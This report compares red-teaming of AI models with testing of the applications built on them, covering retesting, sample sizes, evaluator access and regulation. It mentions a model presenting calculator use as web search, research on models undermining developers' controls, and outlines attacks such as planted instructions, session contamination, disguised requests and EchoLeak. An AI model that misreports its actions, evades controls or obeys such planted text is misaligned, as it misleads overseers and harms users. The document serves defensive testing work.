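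Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting the rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. Even with real conversations and the right model, an imperfect copy of the application produced an inaccurate rate.

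OpenAI also uses models to review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. It found that these were about twice as likely to contain a breach of its rules for model behaviour. The simulation study excluded API traffic, so tenants who use the letting agency's chatbot would not have contributed to it. The agency would have to report its own findings.

### What should trigger a retest

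A change to any part of an application can make earlier test results outdated. Microsoft observed in 2023 that developers often revise the system prompt in response to feedback, and that AI systems change faster than traditional software. Repeating the full cycle of tests after every edit would be too expensive, so the team has to decide what each change is most likely to affect.

| Change | What to retest first |
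|---|---|
| New model version | Known failures of the model through the API, then every measurement set in the application |
| New system prompt | Every measurement set in the application, including harmless requests it should answer |
| New tool | Whether the model misuses a simulated version, then the real tool's permissions and approval steps |
| New data source | Whether the application obeys planted instructions or reveals private information |
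| New group of users | An open-ended round with people from that group, since the old list may omit their problems |

Other people can also change the application. If an attacker rewrites the description of an outside tool, for example, an agent may behave differently even though no code has changed. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) therefore advises companies to use a fixed version of every outside tool and monitor its description for changes.

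New knowledge about attacks is another reason to retest. After a year of red-teaming agents, Microsoft added seven categories to its list of ways agents can fail. One is session contamination, in which an attacker plants information early in a task to influence the agent's later decisions. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal this failure, because no single step looks clearly wrong.

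Teams can automate much of the retesting. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a free tool that lets engineers turn red-team findings and real incidents into tests that run whenever someone changes the product. An engineer who adds a tool or data source can add its safety test in the same update. Since an agent may behave differently each time, engineers can run a test repeatedly and require, for example, that an action be safe in at least 80% of runs.

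An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would still pass a test that requires eight safe runs out of ten about 38% of the time. An 80% threshold is also far too low for some actions. For example, a letting agency would not accept a chatbot that sent one in five repair bills to the wrong tenant.

### Choosing among combinations

Suppose the agency is considering three models and wants to serve tenants, landlords and contractors, in English and Polish, with or without the booking tool. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Testing each with 1,000 conversations would take 36,000 conversations. Four more settings with two options each would raise the number of combinations to 576.

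Software testers often deal with this by covering every pair of options instead of every combination. Each model would appear at least once with each user group, each language and each setting of the booking tool, and the other options would be paired in the same way. A worked example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) shows that nine combinations are enough for settings of this size, so the team would need 9,000 conversations.

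Even covering all the pairs can be wasteful. In an experiment reported in *SeqTG* (2026), two widely used programs chose the combinations for 100 randomly generated sets of options, and the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. A team with little money could leave out some of those pairs after checking that none of them looks dangerous.

According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. Some of the worst failures in AI applications need three factors together. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot, for example, depended on private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A set of tests could cover every pair of these without combining all three in a single test. The agency should therefore begin with the version it plans to release, add the most dangerous combinations by hand and choose the remaining tests to cover every pair.

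### How many conversations are enough?

A failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations is easy to miss. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 independent trials is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The team would need about 3,000 trials to raise that chance to 95%.

If the team runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures, the true rate could still be well above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

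(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

The team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar conversations would contain about 3,000 failures.

Testing varied wordings of a request can reveal failures that repeating one wording may miss, because a failure may depend on how someone phrases the request. Suppose that one wording in 100 fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.1%. A team that tries 1,000 random wordings once each has a 63% chance of seeing a failure. If it picks one wording at random and tries it 1,000 times, the chance is about 1%.

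Real models can be even more sensitive to wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models harmful requests without any jailbreak. They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings, which meant almost the same thing.

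Repeating the same request also revealed failures that a single try had missed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share of requests rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Few teams can afford 10,000 answers to every request, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, collect *k* answers from the altered model and correct for the change:

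estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models would write answer *x*ᵢ, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

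Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' weights, so a deployer that rents a closed model cannot use their method. They tested fairly small models on single questions, outside any application, and relied on automated judges. The method is better suited to developers, but any team can follow the advice to try many wordings and repeat the important ones.

OpenAI does not expect even its very large simulation to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It still relies on red-teaming for rare but severe harms, because an attacker or a skilled tester can deliberately create conditions that ordinary users almost never produce.

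### Lessons from over 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, both models and applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work. They recommend starting from the harm a product could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker or an ordinary user might cause it. They also found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as methods that need heavy computation and full access to the model.

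Many of the team's operations combined several weaknesses. In one, testers prompted an application in a less common language to discover its internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the application generate a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

One of the paper's five case studies concerns an AI video-processing application that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could make the application's server send requests to internal systems closed to outsiders. The product team updated FFmpeg and ran it in isolation from the network. Testing the model could not have found the flaw, which was in FFmpeg. The case also suggests retesting a product when someone discovers a flaw in one of its components.

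Bullwinkel and colleagues described their own employer's work and chose the cases. They do not report how many faults the team found in models and how many in applications. Their experience is good evidence that applications have faults of their own, but it cannot show how much a separate test of the model usually adds.

### What automated red-teaming can replace

The same team built PyRIT, a free toolkit for automating attacks, because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent uses PyRIT to test a model or an application. The agent starts with a set of harmful requests and can disguise them, for instance by reversing the letters or converting the text to Morse code. Another model evaluates the replies, and the agent reports an attack success rate. Microsoft recommends running it when choosing a model, after upgrading the model and before release.

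This can replace much of the repetitive work of trying known attacks on each new version, but not testing with ordinary users, because the tool simulates only attackers. Microsoft also cautions that the tool uses invented data, that its simulated tools don't behave fully like real ones, and that the judge can wrongly count a reply as harmful, so it advises people to review the results before acting on them. For the letting agency, the tool might find a disguised request for violent content, but it isn't designed to report a gas leak and check whether the advice is right.

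Agents are harder to test automatically. Microsoft (2025) extended the tool to cover them, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* identifies gaps in PyRIT's ability to track what an agent has stored or changed and to analyse its behaviour over long tasks.

Human experts are still better than models at judging some answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but were less reliable at judging answers about medicine and computer security. The team needs people to imagine how a reply would affect someone in distress, and has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests.

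### How practitioners work

Interviews with practitioners suggest that many tests leave out the application and its users. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. These practitioners often neglected context, choosing prompts because they were plentiful, available or already accepted by other researchers. They tended to assess risks for a generic population, without considering groups such as teenagers or older adults.

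Nineteen of the 22 people tested only single questions and answers, so they could not have found failures that develop over a conversation. None had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming, although some thought it would help. Unlike most, one research scientist first asked what the application was for, such as serving an insurance company's customers, and then chose the data.

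Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to academic research than to how companies test their products. But the problem can spread, because ten participants reused existing collections and often adopted their definitions of harm. A company that downloads one of these collections may also test for harms that have little to do with its product.

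For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including several at technology companies. Testing often took place just before a product's release, when it was hard to change the design in response to the findings. Few interviewees used research on real users to decide which harms to look for. Eleven of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them.

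Some of the obstacles were organizational rather than problems with testing methods. At a social media company, one team checked AI-generated comments against assigned lists of keywords and did not discuss other risks. A tester at an outside contractor recalled that furious managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks because the managers wanted the defenders to win.

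## Who should test which level, and when can one be skipped?

The developer of a model and the company that builds on it can each run tests that the other cannot. The developer has early versions of the model, can make one that never refuses, and can still change the model or delay its release. But once thousands of companies have bought access, the developer cannot see most of the instructions they write, the documents they connect to the model, or the people who use their applications.

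A deployer knows its users and can ask some of them to try the product, but it usually gets only the finished model, with the developer's safety training in place and perhaps a filter that the supplier controls. The obvious division of work is for the developer to test the model and the deployer to test the application, but this works only if each tells the other what it learns.

### What the developer and the deployer need from each other

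To avoid repeating the developer's tests, a deployer needs to know:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and with which filters switched on
- whether the tests used chat alone or also documents and tools
- which languages and kinds of user they covered
- which failures remained at release
- when the model will change.

The developer needs to know what people are building, which tools the model will control and which failures the deployer has traced to the model. A developer may withhold a list of working attacks because it would help attackers, and a deployer may not want to describe an unreleased product or share its customers' conversations. The developer can tell deployers more under a confidentiality agreement than it can publish, and a deployer can send a short reconstruction of a failure instead of the real conversation.

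Two companies can each test their part carefully, and truthfully report doing so, but still leave a gap. Suppose a developer sends its model thousands of harmful requests in plain chat, and the letting agency sends its finished chatbot hundreds of ordinary tenants' questions with the booking tool connected. Nobody has sent the model harmful requests while it has tools, even though refusals were weakest in that setting in several experiments.

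The gap can widen when more companies are involved. The agency might buy a tenants' chatbot from a software firm that rents the model from a cloud company, and the cloud company might add a filter. The software firm has tested the chatbot with sample leases, but the agency uploads real ones. Each company may assume that another has checked whether the chatbot reveals one tenant's details to another. A list of harms that names the company responsible for checking each one would reveal any unassigned harm before it affects a tenant.

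### What outside evaluators can now examine

Outside evaluators have usually had less access than the developer's own testers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models, but many saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Tests of a final version could not have prevented the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo was seeking earlier access for itself, but its point about timing still holds.

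In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as part of a commitment to outside assessment of its "models and safety practices". Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them.

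The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of the models as the main exclusions from METR's access at Anthropic. Without customer data, METR has little chance of learning how a model behaves in products that other companies have built on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and need the company's approval to publish.

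One of those evaluators, Accenture, may come closer to testing applications. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the consulting company will red-team models and test safeguards, drawing on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That should make the tests more realistic, but Accenture will still be testing Anthropic's models rather than the applications built on them.

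OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The agreements cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to the description of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a more exact scope in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: "models during training and internal use". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

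Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The third question concerns an application of sorts, since a model doing OpenAI's internal work has tools, instructions and monitors around it.

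The agreements therefore cover models, the developers' safeguards and OpenAI's own use of its models. None provides for testing the applications that customers build. An evaluator may find a model safe enough to run inside OpenAI and still not know whether a bank's chatbot built on the same model is safe.

The terms also limit what the public can learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on "a handful of OpenAI models" and says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which access requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

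NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

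At Anthropic, deeper access has already come with heavier redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October under older terms, was based only on a company report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much more access. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A deployer that reads such a report has to trust the evaluator's judgement because it cannot check the reasons behind it.

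### What the rules require at each level

The EU's AI Act sets duties for both models and applications, but it uses "deployer" more narrowly than most writing about red-teaming. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model and sells it is the tool's "provider" under the Act, while the employers who use it are the "deployers". A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

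Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Article 55 adds testing for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests on them and document those tests. This adversarial testing is the Act's nearest equivalent to red-teaming.

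Under the EU AI Act, the testing duties for an application depend on its use. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses. A chatbot that only looks up leases and books plumbers would probably not be on the list.

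The two sets of duties start more than two years apart. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists August 2025 as the start of the rules on general-purpose models. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So at the end of 2026, a developer that fails to test a powerful model can be breaking EU law, while the maker of a CV sorter has about a year before the Act requires testing.

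The technical standards are late too. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models and pointed developers to its voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code helps developers show that they comply, but only following an official standard gives them a legal presumption of compliance.

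The code, completed in July 2025, brings model testing closer to application testing. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to test them with software and tools that match their expected use. A developer that follows this advice would test the model as an agent as well as in chat, but would still not test any particular customer's product.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024. The profile is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses generative AI. NIST distinguishes risks in the model or system from those in a particular use, and warns that tests before release may not match the setting in which people use the product. Of the documents compared here, the profile comes closest to Microsoft's advice.

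New York and Illinois have passed binding laws for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A small company that rents a model is not a large frontier developer, so these duties do not apply to it.

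| Rule | Who has the duty | Level | What it asks for | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developer | Model | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Application | Tests suited to the intended purpose | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Model, with realistic tools | Detailed evaluation of severe risks | Since 2025, voluntary |
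| NIST profile | Any organisation | Both | Suggested tests and other precautions | Since 2024, voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Mainly model | Safety framework and incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer | Mainly model | Independent audits | Audits from 2028 |

Companies have no specific legal duty to red-team most ordinary applications. A company that leaks its tenants' records may still break privacy law, but nobody will have told it beforehand which tests to run.

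### The cost of testing twice

Red-teaming both levels is expensive, and a deployer that repeats the developer's work mostly pays for results that already exist. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said assessing a whole agent, including the software around the model, remains expensive.

Sharing results can remove much of the duplication. Suppose, with invented prices, that 200 companies build on one model, that a thorough test of the model costs $50,000 and that a test of each application costs $10,000. If every company does both, they spend $12 million. If the developer tests the model once and each company tests only its application, the total is

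$50,000 + 200 × $10,000 = $2.05 million

Relying on the developer's results saves deployers work only if those results cover what the deployers need to know. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. A high refusal rate in chat, even if the developer measured it honestly, cannot replace a test of the model with tools.

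When a deployer adds documents to an application, "test only what you changed" means testing the whole application with those documents connected. The retrieval experiments showed that checking the documents by themselves is not enough. The deployer can, though, concentrate on questions that would make the application fetch the new documents.

A company can decide whether an extra test is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the chance that it finds a serious fault, multiplied by the harm that fixing the fault would prevent. Only faults that the other tests would miss and that the company can do something about should count. If the letting agency has a 1% chance of finding such a fault with a $50,000 model test, and the harm would be $500,000, the test is worth only $5,000 to the agency. The developer's chance might be 30%, because it can look inside the model and retrain it. If the fault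 would do $20,000 of harm in each of 200 products, the same test is worth $1.2 million to the developer.

These numbers are guesses, and a company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low. The calculation still explains why a test can be essential for one company and wasteful for another.

### A small deployer using a well-tested model

The letting agency can skip most red-teaming of the model. It can use the developer's published results instead of searching for dangerous biological knowledge or new jailbreaks in chat, and those results can also help it choose between models. If the agency did find such a fault, it could do little except switch models or add a filter.

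It should still spend an afternoon putting its own questions to each model through the API before it builds anything. That was how it found the bad advice about the gas valve, and the published results were unlikely to cover boilers.

The agency learns most from testing the application, because nobody else has its repair notes, tenants or booking tool. If the testers have only a few days, they should try to obtain another tenant's details and plant an instruction in a repair note, then watch some real tenants use the chatbot. If the agency buys a ready-made product and changes only the documents, the software firm's tests could replace part of this work.

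If the agency retrained the model, it would need to test it more thoroughly, because the developer's results would then describe a different model. It would also need to do so if it served Polish speakers and the developer had tested safety mainly in English. A new tool that can pay contractors also increases the possible harm, but the extra tests for it belong mostly in the application.

### A chat product almost identical to its model

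If a product is little more than a text box connected to a model, with a short system prompt and no search, memory or tools, full red-teaming of both the model and the product would overlap heavily. A company that owns both can do most of the testing on the product, since that is what people will use, and test the model alone only for dangerous abilities and to check how much the product's safety depends on a filter.

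It has to confirm that the two really are alike, which the earlier comparison of APIs and chat windows gives reason to doubt. The company can send the same 500 conversations by both routes and compare the failure rates. If about 5% fail by each route, chance alone will usually keep the measured gap within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

A ten-point gap would therefore mean that one test cannot replace the other. A one-point gap would be reassuring about common failures but would provide little evidence about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

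A company that puts a plain chat window on someone else's model can rely on the developer's published chat test results more than almost any other deployer can. It still needs to know that the developer tested the same version with the same settings. It should also test some long conversations in the product, since people are likely to talk about anything there, as they did with Bing.

If the chat product gained memory or web search, it would no longer closely resemble the underlying model, and the application would need a proper round of red-teaming. If the owner starts selling API access to the model, the model needs a full test too, because API customers will not get the chat product's filter.

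### A narrow application of a weak model

A parcel company might use a small model to sort complaints into five categories, with software that rejects any output except the five category names. Customers could not get harmful text from this application, so red-teaming the model for it would add almost nothing. An engineer can check the restriction with ordinary software tests, and the model developer's published results can show whether the model handles the customers' languages well enough.

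The application can still fail by choosing the wrong category. Suppose the company receives 100,000 complaints a year, of which 100 mention something dangerous, such as a leaking battery. If the model files 5% of those under "late delivery", five warnings a year go to the wrong team. A tester who tries 1,000 typical complaints can expect only about one to mention a danger, and has about a 5% chance of seeing one misfiled. A tester who writes 200 complaints about dangerous parcels would find about ten such errors. Testers should also check whether a customer can get a refund by writing "file this under lost parcels" in the complaint.

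The answer would change if the model had more freedom or more power. If the model writes replies to customers, its tendency to produce false or offensive text matters again, and the company should at least examine the developer's results on that. If the category triggers an automatic payment, attackers have a reason to manipulate it.

The same simple design can need much more testing when it is put to a different use. A model that sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject" produces no harmful text either, but even a weak one can discriminate, and the AI Act classes CV sorting as high-risk. Solaiman also observed that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a company cannot infer from a model's size what the finished agent can do.

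### Open weights with no application

A company that releases only a model's weights can skip application testing because it has no application to test. It should still test the model, because other people will connect it to tools and documents that the company never sees.

The company's tests of the model should therefore include simple versions of likely applications, such as an agent with a browser and an assistant that reads documents. They should also include a version of the model retrained to stop refusing, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Published results from another developer's model provide a comparison but cannot replace these tests. If the new model, even after retraining, is clearly weaker than models people can already download, a shorter test of its dangerous abilities may be enough. If the company also opens a public website where people can chat with the model, it is also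 a deployer and needs to test that website.

A business that downloads a model's weights cannot assume anyone has done the tests it needs. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to give information to companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. A bank might therefore find a capable open model with almost no published safety results. The bank would have to test the model before testing its own application, or choose a model whose developer has published more. The developer may also have no way of telling the bank about a fault it discovers later, because it does not know who has a copy.
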